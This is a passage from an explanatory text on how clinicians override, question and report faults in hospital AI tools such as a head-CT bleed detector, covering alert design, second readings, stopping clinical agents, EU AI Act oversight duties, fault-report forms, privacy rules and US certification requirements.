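Designers of drug alerts offered more than two choices long ago. Davis (2005), in *Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems*, described an alert that let the physician proceed with an order, revise it, stop it or order more laboratory tests. The last of these is valuable because a doubtful clinician often needs more evidence before deciding. For the bleed detector, a fuller set of choices would look like this:

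| Choice | What the radiologist means | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | There is a bleed | The radiologist phones the emergency doctor at once |
| Change | There is a bleed, but the software marked the wrong place | The same, with the correct place in the report |
| Reject | There is no bleed and no serious doubt | The report goes out as usual |
| Defer | The answer depends on something still to come, such as an earlier scan from another hospital | A provisional report, with a named person and a deadline |
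| Ask a colleague | Another radiologist should look | The scan goes to a named reader, with a deadline |

The "change" option makes little sense for software that marks no location, but doctors usually choose it for a draft note. The "defer" option is dangerous without a deadline because the scan can stay unresolved after the radiologist goes home. If a radiologist closes the window without choosing an option, the log should record "no response", since the radiologist has neither accepted nor rejected the flag.

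Accepting the software's answer should take about as much effort as rejecting it. If accepting takes one click and rejecting takes four clicks and a typed sentence, the design makes tired doctors more likely to accept.

### When to ask for a reason

A hospital can require a reason for every override, for some, or for none. If no reason is recorded, nobody can later tell whether the patient refused a drug or the doctor doubted the advice. But clinicians who must give a reason every time learn to type "n/a" or pick the first option in the menu.

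The burden of giving reasons depends heavily on how often the tool interrupts. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, a radiologist rejects about 88 flags. At ten seconds each, giving reasons would take about 15 minutes per 1,000 scans, which is bearable. But for a drug alert that opens dozens of times a day, it makes sense to ask for a reason only when the possible harm is serious.

A short menu of reasons is enough for most cases, and it can follow the checks clinicians already make: the tool isn't meant for this patient, the input was poor, the clinician knew something the software didn't, the clinician read the same data differently, or the patient declined. A free-text box should be optional except for the most dangerous overrides, where the clinician has to write a chart note anyway. Giving a reason should never delay urgent care, and the clinician can do it after the order has gone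 through.

### Soft stops and hard stops

A stronger barrier can greatly change what clinicians do, but it can also keep treatment from patients who need it. In *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, Strom, Schinnar and Aberra (2010) tested a barrier against prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect and can lead to bleeding. The trial ran from August 2006 to February 2007 and randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two teaching hospitals in Philadelphia to the new alert or to the usual practice. The stop was only "nearly" hard because prescribers could get past it, though only by calling the pharmacy, according to the medical news site HCPLive.

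The clinicians wrote 8,826 prescriptions for the two drugs, and 342 of them set off an alert, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. Strom and colleagues defined the desired response as not reordering the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 111 of 194 alerts with the near-hard stop (57.2%) and 20 of 148 alerts in the comparison group (13.5%).

The university's review board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients had waited too long for treatment, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reported delays of up to three days. Penn Medicine says none of the four came to harm.

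At the comparison group's rate, clinicians would have held back after about 26 of the 194 alerts anyway, so the near-hard stop prevented roughly 85 further orders. About one patient was delayed for every 21 orders prevented. Whether the benefit justified the delays depends on how many of the 85 orders would have caused a serious bleed, which can't be determined from a count of prescriptions. The ten-minute window also makes the alert look more effective than it was, because a clinician who placed the same order after fifteen minutes counted as a success. Even with the near-hard stop, clinicians reordered the drug after 83 alerts.

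Harm of this kind seems to be uncommon in the published studies. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies. Almost all reported better prescribing, and most that examined patient outcomes reported a benefit there too. Besides the Philadelphia trial, the review notes one study in which infections after heart surgery rose after an alert encouraged shorter courses of preventive antibiotics. Most of the alerts in the review interrupted the prescriber, so the evidence for interruption in general is much stronger than the evidence for hard stops.

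Requiring a password is a middle option between a single click and a phone call. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues studied drug interaction alerts that physicians could override this way at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan (*Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, 2015). Typing a password takes a few seconds, makes an absent-minded override less likely, and doesn't depend on anyone answering the phone.

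| Barrier | What the clinician must do | Where it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft stop | Click once | Frequent outputs that are often wrong | Clinicians dismiss it by habit |
| Soft stop with a reason | Pick from a menu | Serious but disputable outputs | Meaningless reasons |
| Password | Type it | Rare, dangerous orders | Irritation if it appears often |
| Hard stop | Meet a condition, such as a call to the pharmacy | Orders that almost no patient needs | Delay for the few who do |
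| Second-person approval | Get a colleague's consent | Irreversible steps that can wait | Nobody is available |

A hard stop suits a fixed rule much better than it suits an AI's estimate. If the software blocked every "no bleed" report on a flagged scan until someone overrode it, it would hold up 88 reports per 1,000 scans in the example department, and 86 of them would be correct. Where a hospital does use a hard stop, the clinician at the bedside should be able to override it in an emergency without anyone else's help, with a review afterwards. Clinicians could bypass the Philadelphia alert through the pharmacy, but four patients still faced delays.

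### When a second person has to agree

At a Senate hearing covered by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts described nurses who cannot override clinical decision software "without the permission of a supervisor who is three floors away". He also introduced a bill on the right to override at the hearing. Markey was relaying what health workers had told him, and his remark doesn't establish how many hospitals work this way. Under such a rule, software could recommend a large volume of fluid for a patient with suspected sepsis, and a nurse who knows that the patient's heart is failing could not override it until the supervisor answered the phone.

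Requiring nurses to get permission before overriding the software prevents some errors, because a senior colleague will catch some mistaken overrides. But nurses can follow bad advice without permission, so the rule does nothing to prevent that error. It also gives the software's output authority over nurses, perhaps without anyone intending it.

A colleague can give a second opinion without having to approve the override, so the clinician responsible for the patient still decides. Among patients with minor trauma, about five in every 100 rejected flags from the bleed detector would be real bleeds. Suppose a second radiologist reads all 100 scans, is as accurate as the first (95% sensitivity and 91% specificity), and makes mistakes independently. The second reader would report a bleed on about 13 scans, and about five of those would be real. If the second reader also sees no bleed, the chance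 of one falls from about 5% to about 0.3%.

The real gain is smaller, because the two readers will make some of the same mistakes. The true chance after two clear readings is between 0.3% and 5%. The second reader is also easily biased. A colleague who hears "the AI has flagged this, but it's just the falx, isn't it?" will probably agree. It is better to send the scan with a neutral question and reveal the flag and the first reading after the colleague has answered.

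Second readings of the 100 scans would take a radiologist five hours, at three minutes each. That seems worthwhile to catch up to five bleeds, but few hospitals have a spare radiologist at night. A sensible rule would require a second reading only when the condition could kill or disable the patient within a day, and would set a time limit for it. If the second reader doesn't answer in time, the first radiologist decides and arranges another safeguard, such as a repeat scan.

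### How breast screening settles disagreements

Breast screening had a routine for handling disagreement before modern AI. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram separately. If they disagree about whether to call the woman back for more tests, a third reader or a small panel decides. This is known as arbitration, or consensus reading when the readers discuss the case together. When AI replaces one reader or works alongside both, its disagreements can go through the same routine.

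In ScreenTrustCAD, a Stockholm trial that Dembrower and colleagues published in 2023, two radiologists and an AI system assessed mammograms from 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram as suspicious, radiologists discussed it to reach a consensus. One radiologist plus the AI would have found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists without the AI.

Several features of arbitration would work elsewhere in a hospital. The rule is fixed in advance, so a reader who disagrees doesn't have to ask permission or make a fuss. Disagreement triggers the same review whether only the radiologist or only the AI suspected cancer, and the arbitrator can see both opinions.

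The routine has limits too. A screening panel can take a few days to meet, but the man who fell needs an answer within the hour. More false flags mean more cases to discuss, and after many of them a panel may start to accept or dismiss the AI's flags without much thought. Cancers that every reader missed also never reach a third reader. For emergency scans, the closest practical equivalent is one named second reader, on site or remote, who must answer within minutes.

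### Orders, phone calls and changes of mind

Clinicians may act on an AI output before another doctor rejects it. Triage software notifies designated clinicians when it flags a scan, and if the emergency doctor is one of them, that doctor may order the drug that reverses the patient's blood thinner before the radiologist opens the scan. If the radiologist then rejects the flag, the best option is for the software to list every order placed after it, so that the doctor who placed each one can keep or cancel it. Cancelling the drug order automatically is unsafe because the doctor may have had other grounds for it, and if the software leaves the order in place without alerting anyone, the pharmacy may release the drug.

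Requiring a second opinion before an order goes through can delay treatment. In the meantime, the hospital can hold the order, release it in full, or release enough to last until the review. With an antibiotic, the pharmacy might send the first dose at once and hold the rest until a pharmacist has reviewed the drug combination. If the Philadelphia alert had worked this way, the two patients who waited for an antibiotic could have started it without the delay. Even a first dose can sometimes cause harm, so the hospital has to decide for each drug whether to release one before the review.

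Anyone who would act differently if they knew about an override needs to be told. For the man who fell, the radiologist should phone the emergency doctor, because a written report that says "no bleed" conflicts with the notification on the doctor's phone, and a busy doctor may believe whichever came last. The call should cover the flag, the radiologist's reading and how much doubt is left. The patient's nurse needs to know which symptoms to watch for. The Royal College's draft proposes a similar safeguard one step earlier, in which radiographers flag critical findings directly to the radiologist, whatever the software has done.

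Clinicians also change their minds, so an acceptance should be as easy to take back as a rejection. If a repeat scan in the morning shows a thin bleed, the day radiologist adds a dated correction and leaves the first entry readable. Everyone who heard the first reading has to be told about the correction, preferably in the same way, because a doctor who was told "no bleed" on the phone can easily miss a correction that only updates the record.

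### Agents that have already acted

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026) points out that most academic medical centres wrote their governance rules for AI that only advises. It also describes AI that acts, for example by placing a message in a patient's portal, requesting an insurer's approval or updating a medication list. In each case, a human supervises in name but doesn't approve each step.

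The AMA released a governance framework for AI agents in healthcare in October 2026. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework starts from the principle that agents performing clinical functions need supporting evidence and must keep performing well. It then sets out four questions about which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for what it does. Designers of an override step can turn these questions into settings: a list of permitted tasks, the conditions in which the agent must stop and wait, and a named person who receives the work when it stops.

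The agent can pause by waiting for approval before it acts, or by announcing the action and going ahead after a delay unless someone cancels. The second option is more convenient, but it treats a lack of response as consent, and at night a lack of response usually means that nobody has seen the announcement. It is therefore acceptable for a follow-up appointment but not for a clot-dissolving drug.

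Undoing an action is often harder than it looks. Staff can restore a medication list only if the software kept the old version, and they must also find out who used the wrong one in the meantime. Nobody can take back a message that a patient has read, though a clinician can phone with a correction. Designers should sort an agent's tasks by whether someone can undo them, and put the approval step before the ones that can't be undone.

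A handover is necessary because an agent may stop halfway through a task. Suppose an agent is switching a patient from one blood thinner to another, and a doctor presses stop after it has cancelled the old drug but before it has ordered the new one. The patient now has neither, although the screen shows that the agent stopped as instructed. A safe design treats the two orders as a pair, so that the agent either completes the switch or restores the old order before it stops. The accountable clinician then gets a list of what the agent finished, left half done and never started.

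Any clinician treating the patient should be able to stop an agent, but restarting it can be reserved for the accountable person. The exception is an agent that monitors the patient for danger, for instance by tracking oxygen levels overnight. Stopping it removes a protection, so the software should keep it running until a person has agreed to take over the monitoring.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

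European law turns some of these choices into duties. The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, explains that most AI medical devices fall into this group because they need an outside body's assessment before sale, although the requirements will not apply to them until August 2028. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the manufacturer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

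1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
2. stay aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

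The words in the fourth item describe different acts. The radiologist disregards the flag by reporting the scan as clear. An override replaces the output with the clinician's own decision, as when a doctor enters a different dose from the one proposed by the software. Reversing an output means undoing its effects, which for triage software would mean returning the scan to its old place in the queue. The fifth item matters most for agents, and the half-finished switch of blood thinners is a good test of whether a halted system is in a safe state.

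The manufacturer can build the safeguards into the product or specify them for the hospital to carry out. A bleed detector might come with an off switch and instructions for the hospital to arrange second readings. The article doesn't limit how many clicks an override can take, and it doesn't mention reasons for an override or time limits. A reject button three menus deep would arguably fail the test of effective oversight, but a manufacturer could dispute that. The article requires confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, so a medical override doesn't need a second person's approval under it.

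The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A nurse who has to find a supervisor before every override has little authority in the ordinary sense. Assigning oversight to the supervisor instead may satisfy the wording, but then the person with the authority to override isn't the person who can see the patient.

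These duties make an override possible but do little to ensure that people use it well. A product can meet all of them and still have users who accept nearly all its output. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, one expert complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea". The trial of AI-trained physicians described earlier supports the complaint.

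### Practising on wrong outputs

Clinicians rarely practise an override before they need one. The Royal College's draft suggests simulated or offline training in which staff interpret AI outputs and override incorrect ones with no patient involved. The draft cites no trial of this training, and none of the trials described earlier tested it. The case for it therefore rests on common sense and on the record of simulation in other emergency training.

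If every output in the exercise is wrong, people learn to reject everything. A useful set of cases for the bleed detector would include real bleeds that the software flagged and most people miss, false flags on thickened membrane, bleeds the software failed to flag, and a child's scan that it never analysed. The proportions should be close to those in the hospital, or the trainer should at least say how they differ. The trainer should score wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, because a single overall mark can hide the fact that a reader accepts every output.

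Staff should also rehearse the override procedure by sending a scan to the second reader, phoning a colleague who plays the emergency doctor, canceling an order that followed a flag, and stopping an agent halfway through a task. They should do some of this at night with the usual night staff, when they are most likely to discover a phone number that nobody answers. They should repeat the exercise when a software update changes the screen or the tool's typical errors.

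### A model procedure and a sample note

The procedure below is for the bleed detector and would need changes for other tools. The time limits are examples, and each hospital has to set its own.

1. Check the status line to see whether the software flagged the scan, analysed it without a flag, or did not analyse it. Read the whole scan in every case.
2. If you doubt the output, check whether the tool is meant for this patient, whether the images are good enough, and whether you know something the software does not. Look for an earlier scan.
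3. Record your choice: accept, change, reject, defer or ask a colleague. Pick a reason for a rejection from the menu. In an emergency, do this afterwards.
4. If you reject a flag for a condition that could kill or disable the patient within a day, send the scan to the named second reader with a neutral question. The second reader answers within 20 minutes.
5. If the second reader does not answer, or disagrees with you, issue a provisional report that states the doubt. Arrange a repeat scan or a third reading.
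6. Phone the treating doctor without waiting for the second reader if the patient is getting worse. Otherwise phone as soon as you have the second reading. Report the flag, the readings and the remaining doubt.
7. The treating doctor reviews every order that followed the flag and keeps or cancels each one. While doubt remains, the doctor prefers steps that are easy to reverse, such as observation.
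8. Write a chart note, and name the person who will follow up.
9. If anyone's reading changes, add a dated correction and phone everyone who heard the earlier one.
10. If the software may be at fault, file a fault report once the patient is safe.

A chart note should let a doctor who arrives at eight in the morning understand what happened and what to do next. It records when the radiologist saw the flag, the reason for rejecting it and the doubt that remains. Complaints about the software's general record belong in a fault report. In the note for the man who fell, apixaban is his blood thinner:

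> 02:44. This is a head CT of a 74-year-old man who fell at home and takes apixaban. AI triage software flagged the scan for suspected intracranial bleeding but gives no location. I saw the flag at 02:12, before reading the scan. I see no definite bleed. There is a thin bright strip along the falx, which I think is thickened membrane, but I cannot rule out a thin subdural bleed there. No earlier head scan is available. Dr B read the scan at 02:31 without knowing about the flag or my reading, and saw no definite bleed. I phoned Dr C in the emergency department at 02:36 and explained the flag, both readings and the remaining doubt. Dr C had not placed any orders in response to the flag. Dr C and I agreed not to reverse apixaban now and to hold the 08:00 dose until the repeat scan is reported. The patient will have neurological checks every 30 minutes and a repeat CT at 08:00, or immediately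 if he has worsening headache, vomiting, drowsiness or new weakness. Dr D, the day radiologist, will read the repeat scan and phone the result to the emergency department.

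## Reporting a fault from inside the software

In the last step of the model procedure, the radiologist files a fault report if the software may be at fault. With some products, the radiologist must first find an email address. Hugh Harvey, a London radiologist who also works for the consultancy Hardian Health, raised this problem at the European Congress of Radiology on 5 March 2026. He said busy radiologists probably won't search the documentation for an address to report a single case, and called this "not a proportionate postmarket process for what are high-risk devices" (Carey 2026, in *ECR*).

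Harvey wants manufacturers to take feedback on individual cases from within the radiologist's normal workflow. A manufacturer that can't build such a channel should arrange one with the PACS supplier or with a marketplace, a platform that delivers AI products from several companies. Sergey Morozov, an AI consultant who helped lead the session, described a pilot of this kind. Peter Mildenberger, a professor, aims to put a feedback protocol into PACS so that radiologists can reject an AI result when it is really wrong. Morozov added that somebody has to check the rejected results.

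That checking may take longer than the reporting. Harvey estimates that radiologists who use AI see discrepancies in up to 5–10% of their reports, and the study mentioned earlier found disagreement on about one head scan in 22. At Harvey's upper figures, 1,000 scans would produce 50 to 100 discrepancies. Reporting them all by email, at ten minutes each, would take 8 to 17 hours. With a form that the software has mostly filled in, each might take 30 seconds, or 25 to 50 minutes in total. Checking the fault reports at three minutes each would then take 2.5 to 5 hours.

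Harvey thinks all discrepancies need to be reported and collected, even though many are harmless. The override log can collect most of them without effort from the radiologist, who then has to file a report only when something suggests a fault. If every false flag needed its own report, unusual cases would be hard to find among errors the manufacturer had already disclosed. But a lack of reports doesn't show that the software is safe. Harvey pointed out that published post-market data make radiology AI look extremely safe because very few people publish such reports.

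### What one click should record

The report button should sit beside the scan, separate from the flag and the Reject button, so that doctors can also report a missed bleed or the child's scan that the software never analysed.

Clicking the report button should save a copy of the case as it stands at that moment. A risk score may change when the next blood test arrives, and an overnight software update may make the original output impossible to reproduce. The clinician can then finish the report at the end of the shift, using the saved copy.

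The saved copy needs enough detail for someone who wasn't there to find the cause. It needs the software version, because an error may start with an update. If the product is built on another company's language model, it needs that model's version too. The copy should also include the hospital's settings, since a department that has lowered the threshold for flags will get more false flags.

The record has to include the time at each stage, because a single time stamp doesn't show where a delay occurred. Suppose a flag appears 40 minutes after the scan. If the scan took 38 minutes to reach the AI software, the fault is probably in the hospital's network or the PACS. If the software produced its result within three minutes but the worklist didn't show it for another half hour, the platform supplier has to investigate.

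The record should also separate what the AI produced from what the clinician saw. If the AI sends a heat map that the PACS fails to display, a radiologist who reports that the flag gave no location is describing a display fault. For a drafting or chat tool, the software has to save the exact input and output text, because the same question can produce a different answer an hour later. For an agent, it has to save each step and any approval.

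Finally, the record has to pair the AI's output with what the clinician did, because the final decisions alone don't show how often clinicians overrule the AI. One example is Medicare's pilot of AI in prior authorisation, the approval that some treatments need before Medicare will pay. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and 84% had approval after clinicians reviewed them. The reviewers therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or 58%.

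### A report on the man who fell

After writing the chart note at 02:44, the radiologist opens a report. It might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Report | No. 417, opened 02:50, sent 02:51 | Software |
| Case reference | The hospital's code for this scan, without name or date of birth | Software |
| Product | AI triage software 4.2.1, default settings; PACS viewer 11.3 | Software |
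| Input | Head CT without contrast, thin slices, complete | Software |
| Output | Suspected intracranial bleeding, no location given | Software |
| Times | Scan finished 02:04; reached the AI 02:06; flag produced and shown 02:09; radiologist saw it 02:12 | Software |
| Clinician's action | Asked a colleague, who saw no definite bleed at 02:31; deferred until repeat CT at 08:00 | Software |
| Orders placed after the flag | None | Software |
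| Type of problem | Possible false flag | Radiologist |
| Harm | Not yet known | Radiologist |
| Comment | Bright strip along the falx, probably thickened membrane. Third flag this week on a scan where I found nothing else. | Radiologist |
| Reporter | Name visible only to the hospital's safety team | Software |

The radiologist filled in three fields. One flag of this kind wouldn't justify a report, but this is the third in a week, and that fact appears only in the comment field.

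The menu for the type of problem should be short. Seven options would cover most cases: false output, missed finding, late or absent output, wrong or outdated patient data, confusing display, unwanted action by an agent, and "other". A longer menu gives more precise categories, but tired people are likely to choose "other" or the first option.

The fault report form is more useful if it asks what happened after the error: it harmed the patient, it changed the treatment without known harm, someone caught it first, or the result isn't known yet. If the form asks only whether a patient could have been harmed, the answer for a bleed detector is nearly always yes, which doesn't help anyone sort the reports. A report of actual harm should also trigger a phone call to the hospital's safety team, partly because the manufacturer may have a legal deadline for telling the regulator.

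Choosing "Not yet known" should set a reminder, so that the day radiologist who reads the repeat scan can complete the report. If that scan shows a thin bleed, the flag was right and two radiologists missed the bleed. The software should keep the first version of the report and add the correction to it, as with the chart note. Some people at the congress worried that a recorded disagreement could be used against a radiologist, and a report like this one could be, because it would record the missed bleed.

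### Who receives the report

The radiologist shouldn't have to decide whose fault it is. At 02:50 nobody knows, and the obvious recipient may be the wrong one. The type of problem and the saved times are enough for a first sorting:

| Problem | Who investigates first | Who else may be responsible |
|---|---|---|
| False flag or missed finding | Manufacturer | Hospital, if it uses the tool on unsuitable patients |
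| Late or absent output | Platform supplier | Hospital network, manufacturer |
| Wrong or outdated patient data | Hospital IT | Platform supplier |
| Confusing display | Whoever designed the screen | Hospital, if it chose the layout |
| Unwanted action by an agent | Manufacturer, after the hospital has paused the task | Hospital, if it set the permissions |

Reports could go straight to the manufacturer or through the hospital. The direct route is faster and closer to what Harvey asks for, but the hospital may then never hear about a fault in a tool it uses every night. If everything goes through the hospital, a safety officer's holiday can delay a report for weeks. The best arrangement sends the full report to the hospital and, at the same time, a technical extract without patient details to the manufacturer and the platform supplier. The hospital can supply more if either company needs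 it.

The hospital should keep the report open until it is satisfied with the manufacturer's answer. In the Royal College of Radiologists' example, the tool had worked as specified, so the manufacturer could fairly have closed a report about the child's scan as "no fault found", but only the hospital could change the worklist.

Several clinicians may report the same event, and the hospital may forward a report that the platform supplier has already sent. A shared report number lets everyone recognise these duplicates. When reports describe what looks like the same fault affecting different patients, the hospital should link them but count each one, because the number of affected patients helps to show how serious the fault is.

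### What may leave the hospital

Privacy law lets hospitals include more patient information in fault reports than clinicians may expect. Under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, a hospital may send patient information to the manufacturer of an FDA-regulated product without the patient's authorisation, for purposes that include adverse event reports and post-market surveillance. It must limit what it sends to the minimum necessary. For software that FDA does not regulate, the hospital would normally rely on a business associate agreement, the contract under which a supplier handles patient information on its behalf. Whether FDA regulates a product therefore affects how the hospital may share patient information as well as the manufacturer's duties, and a compliance officer should settle this before the tool goes live.

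The hospital can avoid most of these conditions by removing the patient's identity. One HIPAA method requires removing 18 kinds of identifiers, including names, record numbers and dates more specific than the year. The technical extract can meet this standard without losing much, because the manufacturer needs to know that the flag took three minutes to appear but doesn't need the date.

Identifying details are harder to remove from images. A head CT with thin slices can contain enough detail for software to rebuild the patient's face, and HIPAA's list of identifiers includes full-face photographs and comparable images. The hospital can blur or remove the face before it sends the scan. It can also keep the scan and let the manufacturer's engineer examine it on the hospital's own system, which is often simpler for a single case. A hurried clinician may also type the patient's name into a free-text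 comment, so a person should read comments before the hospital sends them.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European hospital needs a legal basis for sending the data and, because it is health data, a further ground for using it, such as a law on the safety of medical devices. If the hospital replaces the patient's name with a code, the GDPR still applies to the data it holds, because it can still look up the patient. A manufacturer that investigates the fault on the hospital's instructions is usually a processor, and a contract governs what it may do. If it wants to keep the scan to train its next version, it becomes responsible for that use and needs its own legal basis. A separate tick box on the hospital's side, "may be used to improve the product", keeps the two purposes apart. If the manufacturer's engineers work outside Europe, the GDPR's rules on international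 transfers also apply.

The GDPR also protects the radiologist's data, since the report records who did what and when. Manufacturers rarely need the reporter's name, and the hospital can pass on any questions they have.

### Getting an answer

Radiologists have little reason to report another fault if they never hear what happened to their first report. The software can immediately send a receipt with the report number, but this shows only that the form worked. Someone at the hospital should confirm within a few working days that they have read the report and name the person who is investigating it.

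The final answer should give a cause and a consequence. For report 417, the hospital might write that the manufacturer has reproduced the flag, that thickened membrane triggered it, and that the manufacturer will test the next version on similar scans. Other honest answers are that the error falls within the published rate, that the hospital's own settings caused it, that the flag was right, or that nobody could reproduce the problem. If nobody could reproduce it, the answer should name the version tested, because an update may have removed the fault and the next one could bring it back.

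The manufacturer's reply should go to the whole department, not just the person who filed the report. The night radiologist may be a temporary doctor who has left by the time it arrives, and the next one will see the same bright strip. If the investigation confirms a weakness in the software, the best place to note it is the line of known errors beside the flag.

### Thumbs, forms and free text

Many chat and drafting tools ask for a thumbs up or a thumbs down. This takes a second or two, but it says very little. A doctor may give an AI-drafted note a thumbs down because it is too long, or because it says the patient has no chest pain when the patient came in with chest pain. A thumbs up may come from a doctor who didn't notice the mistake. The times in this table are rough estimates:

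| Method | Effort | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | 1–2 seconds | Spotting a sudden change after an update | Doesn't say what was wrong |
| Short form, mostly filled in | 20–40 seconds | Sorting reports and finding the cause | Misses problems that aren't on the menu |
| Free text | 1–3 minutes | New or complicated faults | Slow to write and to read |
| Corrections to a draft | None beyond normal work | Finding errors that doctors fixed | Mixes errors with matters of style |

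The methods work best in combination. A thumbs down can open the short form, which ends with an optional comment, so the clinician can stop after any step and still have given useful feedback. A thumbs down on a treatment recommendation should at least bring up a question about whether the advice was unsafe, because reports of dangerous answers shouldn't wait in the same queue as complaints about length.

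Corrections to drafts take clinicians no extra effort to report, but they need sorting. If a doctor changes "left knee" to "right knee" before signing, the software can record the change automatically. The record doesn't show whether a deleted sentence was false or merely unnecessary, and it omits false sentences that the doctor left in.

Low response rates make ratings a poor measure of accuracy. Suppose doctors rate 20 of 1,000 drafted notes and give 12 of them a thumbs down. That 60% figure can't be applied to all the drafts, because people who are annoyed are more likely to click. With 980 drafts unrated, the ratings are compatible with anything from 12 bad drafts to 992. A hospital that wants to know the error rate has to check a random sample of all drafts, including those nobody complained about. It should also publish the response rate with any satisfaction figure, especially for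 note-taking and chat tools, whose vendors may quote the share of positive ratings without saying how many users responded.

### The American rule on feedback

A 2024 American rule, HTI-1, requires some software to collect clinicians' feedback, but this requirement mostly doesn't cover AI. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic health record software, issued the rule. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, and 96% of hospitals had it in 2021.

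The relevant criterion is 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), on "decision support interventions", ONC's broad term for advice and warnings. ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) states that the software must let users give electronic feedback on evidence-based interventions, and that the record must contain at least the intervention, the action taken, any feedback the user gave, the user, the date and the location. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) tells clinicians that they can get an export of their own feedback in a machine-readable format.

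"Evidence-based" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. HIMSS's *Decision Support Interventions Criterion for Certified Health IT* (2023), a fact sheet from a health technology association, explains that these interventions are ones that the software actively presents to the user and that are not predictive. ONC's *Decision support interventions* defines a predictive intervention as technology that supports decisions with models that derive relationships from training data and produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. That covers most of what people now call medical AI. The results for common tools are roughly these:

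| Tool | Does the feedback requirement cover it? |
|---|---|
| Fixed-rule reminder that a kidney test is overdue | Yes, in certified software |
| Warning about two drugs that interact | Doubtful, because a separate criterion covers these checks |
| Sepsis score learned from past patients | No, it is predictive |
| Note drafted by a language model | No, it is not an evidence-based intervention |
| Link to reference material | No, ONC left such links out of the criterion |
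| Bleed detector in the PACS | No, it is a separate product and learned from data |

The developer decides whether its product meets the definition of "predictive", and ONC does not assess individual algorithms. The feedback requirement can therefore cover a sepsis alarm built on a fixed scoring rule but not one trained on past patients' data, even though the two look nearly the same to a nurse.

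Even for the tools it covers, the requirement provides much less information than a fault report needs. With the minimum fields, a hospital could learn that a doctor on ward 5 overrode a kidney warning on 3 March and wrote "patient on dialysis". It could not see which test result triggered the warning or which version of the rule was running, unless the developer had added those fields. The criterion requires software that can record and export this feedback, but it doesn't oblige a hospital to read the export, send it to a manufacturer or answer the clinician.

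ONC's HTI-5 proposal, published in the Federal Register on 29 December 2025, would cut other parts of the same criterion. Developers would no longer have to make "source attributes" (facts about a tool's purpose, data and testing) available to users, or manage the risks of their predictive tools. The feedback paragraph would stay, but would move from (b)(11)(ii)(C) to (b)(11)(ii)(B) because ONC wanted to delete the paragraph before it.

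The final rule appeared on 28 October 2026, and most of it takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by the congressional watchdog GAO. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) says the rule removes the source attributes and the risk management duties, as proposed. The feedback requirement therefore appears to survive under its new number. A hospital that wants to rely on it in a contract should check the amended regulation, because the final rule may differ from the proposal.

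ONC defended the removals partly by saying it had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened a source attribute. Nonalgorithmic reports that public commenters objected because the information was mainly for the hospital teams that buy and oversee the tools, not for clinicians on shift. Those teams also need it to judge fault reports. If they don't know which patients a sepsis score was meant for, they can't tell whether a wrong score for a pregnant patient is a fault or a misuse.

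The federal certification rule has required transparency but not feedback for predictive tools, and the transparency requirement will soon end. FDA's rules still apply to the tools that are devices. For the others, Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the old source attributes into their purchase contracts and to keep their own record of overridden alerts, reversed outputs and the time each review took. Certified software can already collect and export comments, so a hospital can also ask its record supplier to switch on this function for predictive tools. That should cost less than building a new channel.

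### Standards that carry the answer back

A report has to pass between products from different companies, which is much easier with a shared format. For advice in the health record, the most developed option is CDS Hooks, a standard that lets the record call an outside decision support service and display its advice as a card. It works with FHIR, the common format for exchanging health data. After the clinician responds, the record can send the service a feedback message recording whether the clinician accepted or overrode the card, when, and why, with the reason given as a code, a comment or both. The standard doesn't require every service to receive these messages, so a hospital has to ask whether a service does before buying it.

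The message has no outcome for a decision the clinician has deferred. A supplier could put "awaiting repeat scan" in the comment, but another company's software couldn't interpret it. The message also lacks standard fields for harm or for the time at each stage, so it can supply an override log but not a complete fault report.

Imaging has its own standard, DICOM, which covers the storage and exchange of scans. AI results stored in DICOM can include the algorithm's name and version. IHE, an organisation that publishes instructions for using such standards together, describes how to store and display these results in its AI Results profile. DICOM also has an object for recording whether a stored result passed, failed or was inconclusive when someone assessed it. "Inconclusive" fits the man's scan better than "accepted" or "overridden".

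Triage software may leave no result in the archive for the radiologist to assess. If the bleed detector only sends a notification and changes the scan's position in the worklist, the PACS has nothing to attach the radiologist's verdict to. The hospital can ask the manufacturer to make the software store a small result for every scan, including those it analysed but did not flag and those it did not analyse. A radiologist could then mark a missed bleed as easily as a false flag.

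## Reviewing reports and override data in the hospital

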